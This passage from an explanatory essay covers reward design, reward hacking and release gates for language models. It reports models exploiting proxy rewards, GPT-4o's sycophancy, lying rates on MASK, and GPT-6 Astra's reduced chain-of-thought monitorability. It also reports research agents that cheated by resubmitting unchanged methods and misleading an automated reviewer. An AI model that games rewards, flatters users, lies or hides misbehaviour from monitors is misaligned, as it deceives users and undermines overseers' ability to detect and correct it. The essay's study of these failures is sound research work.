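|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
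| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Constraint with adjustable penalty | 22.2% | 9 | 20.6% |
| Separate normalisation | 21.7% | 9 | 20.2% |
| Gated reward | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

Only the gate avoided the collapse. The experiment tested one version of each method, using MO-GRPO, which is closely related to GDPO, for separate normalisation. A constraint with a different minimum might have done better.

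The team also tried a deliberately worthless second reward for giving a negative number as the answer. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, Qwen3-4B still solved 61.6% of problems, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave negative answers almost every time and solved 4.0%. Weights that are safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another. In programming, a reward for speed led models trained with equal weights to write fast programs that gave wrong results.

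### Two defences

Li and colleagues call their defence Trust-Anchored Gating. With one secondary reward, the formula is:

reward = r₁ × (1 + λr₂) / (1 + λ)

With λ set to 1, brevity increases the reward only when the answer is right. A short right answer gets 1, a long right answer gets 0.5, and a wrong answer gets 0 whether it is short or long.

The developer might not know which reward to put first. Li and colleagues therefore train a copy of the model on each reward alone for 300 steps and pick the reward that changes the model least, because they expect a reward with an easy shortcut to pull the model towards strange behaviour. Correctness changed the model least every time. But they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects what the developer wants, and that the method doesn't suit a system with several equally important goals.

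Yuan and colleagues instead adjust the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that are lagging behind the others, fluctuating or no longer improving. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 55.9% before training, 37.5% with fixed equal weights and 60.7% with adaptive weights. But adaptive weights did worse than fixed ones on the other goals, with the format score falling from 94.4 to 70.2 and the length score from 94.2 to 69.3. On questions that required citations, Llama 3.1 8B improved in both correctness, from 37.4 to 65.7, and citation quality, from 81.0 to 85.4.

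Yuan and colleagues also tested GDPO with fixed equal weights. Its average accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 37.5% for GRPO. This looks inconsistent with the collapse that Li and colleagues found under separate normalisation. The length limits may explain the difference. Li and colleagues rewarded answers under 200 tokens, less than half the untrained model's average, which made it hard for answers to be both short and correct. Yuan and colleagues used a gentler length reward and allowed up to 3,000 tokens. The two studies also trained their models on different problems, so this explanation is untested.

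### When every reward is a proxy

Choosing a policy on the Pareto front guarantees only that no measured score can rise without another falling. Li and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when the scores are stand-ins for what the developer wants. In their experiment with negative numbers, about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. A model that always gives a negative number and gets those 5% right is useless, but it is on the Pareto front for the two rewards because any model that solves more problems must sometimes give a positive number.

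A proxy can make a worse model look as good or better on every measure. Suppose an automatic check passes a citation if the cited passage shares words with the answer, and two models are both 80% accurate. For the first model, 70% of citations pass, and all of those support its answers. For the second, 90% pass, but only 50% of all its citations support its answers, and the other 40% merely share words with them. The second model has the same accuracy and a higher citation score, but it is worse for anyone who relies on its citations.

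Better ways of combining rewards can't fix a reward that is a bad proxy for its goal. Yuan and colleagues say that their adaptive weights balance the rewards but don't ensure that the rewards are valid. Their method will put more weight on a lagging reward even if that reward is a bad proxy.

### A gate in practice

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. The main reward, F1, measured the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. A second reward encouraged answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties discouraged excessive searches, repeated searches and invalid commands.

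Verma first added these together. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, and 88% of answers counted as supported by the text. But the share of new questions answered exactly right had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting off answers and doubled it, but the run collapsed again.

The solution was to multiply the secondary rewards and penalties by a gate that opens gradually as the answer improves:

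reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (secondary rewards − penalties)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The model could no longer earn points for good research habits when its answer was wrong, and the exploitation stopped.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gives some support for a gradual gate. It shows that multiplying two rewards is equivalent to gating when the main reward is 0 or 1, and acts as a soft gate when that reward can take values in between. In the second case, strict thresholds did worse and made responses too short.

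Verma's evidence comes from one practitioner's runs and has gaps. Another run without the gate got worse results but didn't collapse, so adding rewards doesn't always cause collapse. Training on F1 alone did collapse, with the model making many pointless searches, so the secondary rewards were useful too. Some tests of individual rewards never finished. Two evaluations of the best model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma had not resolved the difference.

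The formula also switches off the penalties when an answer is wrong, so a model that fails isn't penalized for wasteful searches. A perfect answer would score below a completely wrong one if its penalties added up to more than about 1.37. Verma later advised keeping penalties for unsafe or invalid actions outside the gate. *StructReward* (2026) similarly gives 0.10 for format whether or not the final answer is correct, but it gives credit for good reasoning steps only when the answer is correct.

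### When the gate almost never opens

Verma warns that a model learns nothing from a gate it almost never passes. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. On about 92% of the problems, all eight attempts fail, so the algorithm has no success to compare with the failures. Verma suggests training on worked examples first, starting with easier problems, or giving partial credit.

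Rewarding a secondary goal only when the main goal is met can weaken progress on the secondary goal, even if the main goal is met often. Liu and colleagues rewarded DeepSeek-R1-7B for brevity only when its answer was right. With GDPO, adding this condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, higher than before training. It also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%, though this was still far below the 85.6% before training. Lowering the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 without the condition had hardly any effect on length.

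### A judge whose scores are comparable

A gate or minimum also needs a score that means the same thing on every question. Correctness checks provide this, but only for questions with a known answer. Ordinary reward models can rank answers to the same question, but a score of 3 might indicate a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) uses a probability as the reward instead. A language model judge estimates the chance that an answer is correct. The researchers average its estimates over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then calibrate them using 1,024 labelled answers, so that a reward of 0.8 means the same thing on every question.

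Their training algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so larger differences in score give a stronger signal. If two answers to one question score 0.50 and 0.52, and two answers to another score 0.10 and 0.90, the second pair gives a signal 40 times as strong. Standard GRPO would give both pairs equally strong signals.

Training with this judge raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the MATH500 test from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training with the answer key. A random reward gave 72.8%. The judge was also better calibrated than an ordinary one built on the same underlying model, with an expected calibration error of 0.074 instead of 0.141. But training with the ordinary judge still gave 75.5% accuracy, and the difference of 1.3 points could be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a better-calibrated reward produces a better model. Agnihotri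 and Kapoor were also testing their own company's judge.

One experiment gave partial credit on problems that the model mostly failed. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong one earned up to 0.5, depending on how far the judge estimated the solution got before its first error. This let the algorithm learn even when all eight attempts failed, which happened in 42% to 51% of groups. Accuracy on MATH500 was 75.7%, not significantly different from the 75.3% reached when the answer key alone determined the reward.

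When the judge replaced the answer key on these hard problems, it became overconfident. It gave answers an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were. In a separate programming test, only 74% of the answers it rated above 90% were correct. If a developer accepted only programs rated above 90%, about a quarter of them would therefore be wrong, unless the developer first recalibrated the judge on code.

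## Does testing each property separately prevent trade-offs?

Developers can also use gates after training, by testing each property of a finished model and releasing it only if every score reaches a set minimum. The argument that this protects every property has four premises:

- Each property has a test that measures it correctly.
- Each threshold marks an acceptable level.
- Any failure blocks the release.
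- Nobody optimises the model against the tests.

If all four premises are true, no released model falls below an acceptable level on any property. The developer also doesn't have to decide how many points of accuracy a point of calibration is worth, as they would with a weighted sum. But this still allows any trade-off that keeps every property above its threshold, and each premise can be false.

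### What passing every gate leaves open

Suppose a model is 92% accurate and the gate requires at least 85%. A new version could lose 7 points of accuracy in exchange for a gain in another property and still pass. Someone who asks 1,000 questions would then get 150 wrong answers instead of 80. The trade-off might be worthwhile, but a list of passed gates wouldn't show that it had happened.

Separate scores also don't show how often two properties occur together. Suppose a model gives right answers in 90 of 100 cases and faithful explanations in 90 of 100:

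| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 80 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | 10 | 0 |

If a system gives right answers in 90 of 100 cases and faithful explanations in 90, but the failures fall on different cases, only 80 cases have both. If the same ten cases fail on both counts, 90 cases have both, but every wrong answer comes with an unfaithful explanation, which might make the errors harder to catch. With five properties at 90% each, all five might hold in only half of the cases.

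### Luck and repeated attempts

A test has a limited number of questions, so a model's score can differ from its true level, the score it would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The standard error is the typical size of this difference. On a 400-question test, it is about 1.8 points for a model that is about 85% accurate. A candidate whose true accuracy is one standard error below the passing score will pass 16% of the time.

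Developers often train many versions of a model. If 20 versions are tested and each has a 16% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%, assuming their results are independent. The chance is lower when the versions answer the same questions, because their results are then positively correlated.

Adding more gates makes rejecting a good model more likely. If each of five independent gates passes a good model 95% of the time, the model passes all five 77% of the time. With 20 such gates, that falls to 36%.

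Allowing one retest per gate would raise the good model's chance of passing all five gates from 77% to 99%, but it would also raise the substandard candidate's chance of passing a single gate from 16% to 29%. A longer test reduces both kinds of mistake. Using four times as many questions halves the standard error, and the substandard candidate then passes a gate only about 2% of the time.

### Rewarding only what tests can measure

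Economists have studied a similar problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some are easy to measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to concentrate on the basic skills tested in standardised exams.

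Suppose a school can measure exam preparation but not the teaching of creative thinking. If the teacher isn't worried about an uncertain income, the best bonus for exam preparation is:

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the school of an extra hour on exam preparation, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on creative thinking, and k is how many hours the teacher takes from creative thinking for each extra hour of exam preparation. If B₁ is £10, B₂ is £16 and k is 0.5, the best bonus is £2 an hour, even though an extra hour of exam preparation is worth £10. If B₂ is £20 instead, the best bonus is zero, and the school should pay a fixed salary. A fixed salary works only because teachers teach some of both without a bonus.

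The effect can be strong enough to rule out bonuses. A homeowner can check whether a builder finished on time, but may not be able to check how carefully the builder worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a careless job is worthless, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time.

The theory is about people with limited time and attention, so it applies more directly to a developer's staff than to a neural network. If a release depends on accuracy and nobody tests faithfulness, staff have a reason to spend their time and computing power on accuracy. One advantage of a gate over a bonus is that once a model is safely above the threshold, further gains on that test bring no reward, so staff can work on something else.

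Goodhart's law describes a related problem, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, if a developer trains a model on leaked test questions, the model's test score no longer predicts how accurate it will be for users. The law generalizes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical relationships used to guide monetary policy tend to break down when officials try to exploit them.

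A score can become misleading even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 1.9 standard errors too high, or more than 3 points on the 400-question test.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested on its own.

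One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to ChatGPT's replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its checks before release gave mixed evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of capabilities and behaviour | Generally good |
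| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. The company decided that the positive results of a user trial outweighed the testers' doubts, and later said this decision was wrong.

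OpenAI's first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback. The user trials relied on similar feedback, including thumbs-up ratings and preferences between replies, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval in the wrong way.

Testing each change separately can also miss a problem that appears when developers combine the changes. Suppose three changes each raise the rate of sycophantic replies by 2 percentage points, and the developer accepts increases of up to 3. Each change passes, but together they may add 6 points or more. OpenAI did test the combined model, but not for sycophancy.

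After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a release over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was an imperfect measurement or a tester's judgement. Human judgement matters because existing tests may not cover the next problem.

### Measuring honesty and accuracy separately

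Separate tests are still necessary because a single overall score can hide a trade-off. In 2022 Stanford researchers introduced HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which measured up to seven properties of 30 models on the same core tasks. The relationship between accuracy and calibration depended on the task. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but better calibrated on the science questions in OpenBookQA.

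Honesty is harder to separate from accuracy, because a false statement can be either a lie or a mistake. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed tests of honesty mostly measure knowledge. In each of the 1,500 cases in their own test, a model first responds to a prompt that pressures it to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement. The researchers also ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, to find out what the model believes, by which they mean an answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure.

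A statement that contradicts the model's belief counts as a lie. Accuracy depends on whether the belief matches the truth. A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is therefore inaccurate but honest.

The leading models of early 2025 lied at rates ranging from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). A developer who treated accuracy as a proxy for honesty would have expected models trained with more computing power to lie less.

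The negative correlation doesn't show that greater accuracy makes models dishonest. MASK counts a lie only when a model contradicts a belief it holds consistently, so a less knowledgeable model has fewer chances to lie. For example, a model that has consistent beliefs in 90% of cases and contradicts 40% of them gets a lying rate of 36%. Another that has them in 60% of cases and contradicts half gets 30%. The second model looks more honest, although it lies more often when it has a belief.

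Evasive replies don't count as lies either, so a model could pass any limit on lying by giving noncommittal answers under pressure. Ren and colleagues report evasion separately, which lets readers see this, but a pass/fail test based only on the lying rate would not detect it.

### A limit on dishonesty

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) turned MASK into a gate. Published in August 2025, it required a dishonesty rate below one in two before the company could deploy a model. It also named a test for sycophancy but set no limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows what happened to both properties in the next main version:

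| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty on MASK | 43% | 49% | 46% | Below 50% |
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% | None |

The reasoning version's dishonesty rate was 6 points higher than Grok 4's and 1 point below the limit. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so that margin could be due to chance. Sycophancy, which had no limit, more than doubled. The card says that training reduced dishonesty and sycophancy, but both rates ended higher than Grok 4's. The card also describes the new model as more natural and fluid in conversation, though the results don't show whether this caused the increases.

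The threshold was also lenient, since eight of the ten models whose lying rates Ren and colleagues list would have passed. *MASK* may also have been the wrong test for xAI's purpose, which was to limit the risk of people losing control of AI. The essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment.

According to the same essay, xAI released another model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) describes the model as designed for programming, where pressure to lie about facts may matter less, so an exemption could be reasonable. But if a developer can exempt a model that fails the gate, passing it is no longer a condition of release.

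Later models learned more directly from penalties for dishonesty. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) explains that another language model judges how serious an undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward accordingly. xAI then tests the result on a modified version of MASK. The more the training situations resemble the test, the less we can infer from a good score about honesty in other situations, even though penalising deception isn't the same as training on the test.

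### What developers require before release

Release policies mostly concern severe harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and finds that they share thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protection against model theft and safeguards for the model's use. None of these shared elements is a minimum standard for accuracy, calibration or faithful explanations.

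xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) makes evaluations a precondition for public release. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But the section on accepting risks gives no numerical limit for dishonesty, and the final decision rests on an overall judgement of the evidence. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* still reports results for sycophancy and for a version of MASK.

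Anthropic assesses a model's overall risk and sometimes accepts an increase. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model overall that the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block even internal use of the model. It also reports a decline in monitorability, meaning how well people or programs can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI reported the decline as a concern but still released the model.

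Other results improved. The model's hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% (The Next Web, 2026). In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

Because monitorability declined, the drop in flags is weaker evidence that the model misbehaves less. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and a monitor catches 8 of them. If the next model misbehaves just as often but hides it better, so that the monitor catches only 4, the number of flags halves. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra* calls fewer attempts at misbehaviour and greater skill at hiding it a frightening combination.

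Astra's improvement may still be real. Most of the evidence that it could evade monitors came from tests in which OpenAI told it to, and it also broke fewer safety and security restrictions in other alignment tests. But a developer who scores misbehaviour and monitorability separately can miss that one result affects how to interpret the other.

### Did reducing one failure worsen another?

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows why it matters which side effects researchers measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to reduce ten problems in language models, including deception, sycophancy, hallucination and concealing uncertainty. For each problem, a team of five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and built on those that scored best. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

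In these runs, each team worked on a single problem. The only checks for side effects were MMLU (knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (instruction following). A method that reduced sycophancy but made the model conceal its uncertainty could therefore pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm capabilities they didn't measure. Anthropic is less cautious in its summary of the study, where it describes the fixes as working "without degrading capabilities".

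The gates also allowed losses on the properties they did cover. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval was entirely below the original model's. If the original model gets 60% of 500 test questions right, each interval extends more than 4 points either way, so the trained model could score 8 points lower and still pass.

In a later experiment with broader checks, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to address all ten problems at once. They rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten problems, made the model refuse harmless requests more often, or made it more aware that it was being tested. They chose this design because fixing one problem can worsen another.

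The agent tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. That solution improved the combined score considerably without a significant loss on any of the ten problems. The result doesn't rule out smaller losses, or losses on properties outside the list, such as the calibration of stated probabilities.

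### Limits on getting worse

A regression limit caps how much worse a new model can score than the previous one. If the limit is 2 points of accuracy, accuracy can't fall from 92% to 85% in a single release. It can still fall that far over seven releases that each lose 1 point, so the developer also needs to compare each model with the best earlier version.

The developer can also require evidence that any loss is small, instead of blocking only statistically significant losses. The whole confidence interval for the loss must then be within the limit. Testing both models on the same questions makes the interval narrower. For two models that are 90% accurate, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1.3 percentage points if each answers a separate set of 1,000 questions. It is about 0.8 points if both answer the same 1,000 questions and exactly one model is right on 60 of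 them.

A strict limit on regressions can block good trade-offs as well as bad ones. A ban on any decline in monitorability would have stopped the release of GPT-6 Astra regardless of its improvements, and a ban on any increase in alignment risk would have stopped Claude Sonnet 5. Developers could allow exceptions but require someone to identify each loss and justify it in writing.

### Hidden tests

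Keeping test questions secret prevents a developer from training on them. Ren and colleagues published 1,000 of MASK's cases and held back 500 to detect models fitted too closely to the public ones. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training) partly with attacks from a model it had not used to generate training data.

Keeping the test hidden doesn't by itself stop a substandard model from passing by luck. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 candidates just below the gate passes, whether or not the test is hidden. With a second test on fresh questions, the chance that a substandard model passes both falls to about 15% if only one candidate that passed the first test can take the second, and to about 40% if all of them can.

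Chen and colleagues found agents exploiting this kind of luck. They identified cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score. One agent called it "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts involved training data designed to imitate a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the automated reviewer, with some attempts counted in more than one group. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked well.

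The study combined several defences. The agents never saw the test questions, and another model checked their code for forbidden data before training began. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend restricting what people may do when their performance is hard to measure.

The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which made its score less reliable as a final result. They then tested the chosen method with Petri, which they had saved for the end and not used in making the choice. Petri puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

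### Scoring properties together

A developer who needs two properties in the same answer can count the cases that have both. In the example with 100 cases, the developer could require both a right answer and a faithful explanation in, say, 85 of them. The model with 90% on each property would fail, because it has both in only 80. The accuracy of this count depends on how well a test can judge faithfulness in a single answer, and existing tests often measure faithfulness by comparing many answers.

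Plotting two scores together can show when a model passes one test by doing worse on another. A model can avoid all harmful answers by refusing every request, but then it wouldn't help people who ask harmless questions. OpenAI therefore plots how safely its models handle harmful requests against how helpful they are on legitimate ones. Astra did better on both than GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models, so its safety gain on these tests did not come from refusing more harmless requests.

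Developers can also combine separate test scores in a way that penalises neglect. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed on several benchmarks, then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the values before taking a root:

| Share of the gap closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
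| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. But the second row still scores higher than the third, so a method can score well while making very little progress on one benchmark. A developer who considers this unacceptable can prevent it by setting a minimum for each benchmark.

### Testing the final decision

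If a system is meant to help people make decisions, its developer can test those decisions directly. People would decide alone, with the old system, or with the new one, and researchers would compare their final choices, counting serious mistakes more heavily. This avoids rejecting a useful model because of one imperfect measure, as an ECE gate would reject Model B in the ten-question example. OpenAI's user trials of GPT-4o, by contrast, recorded what people liked and how they used the model, but not whether its advice was good for them.

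Such tests need many participants. If people are right about 65% of the time, detecting a 3-point improvement with 80% probability takes about 4,000 independent decisions in each group. The gain from explanations in the experiments on car prices, drugs and moles was also roughly 3 points. More decisions are needed when each person makes several, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A developer can't run an experiment of this size for every candidate, but could run one on the few that pass cheaper tests.

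The result also depends on who is deciding and how bad each kind of mistake is for them. For example, the calibrated forecasts of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor are worthless to a judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%, but they would pass a test that included only judges who convict at 10%.
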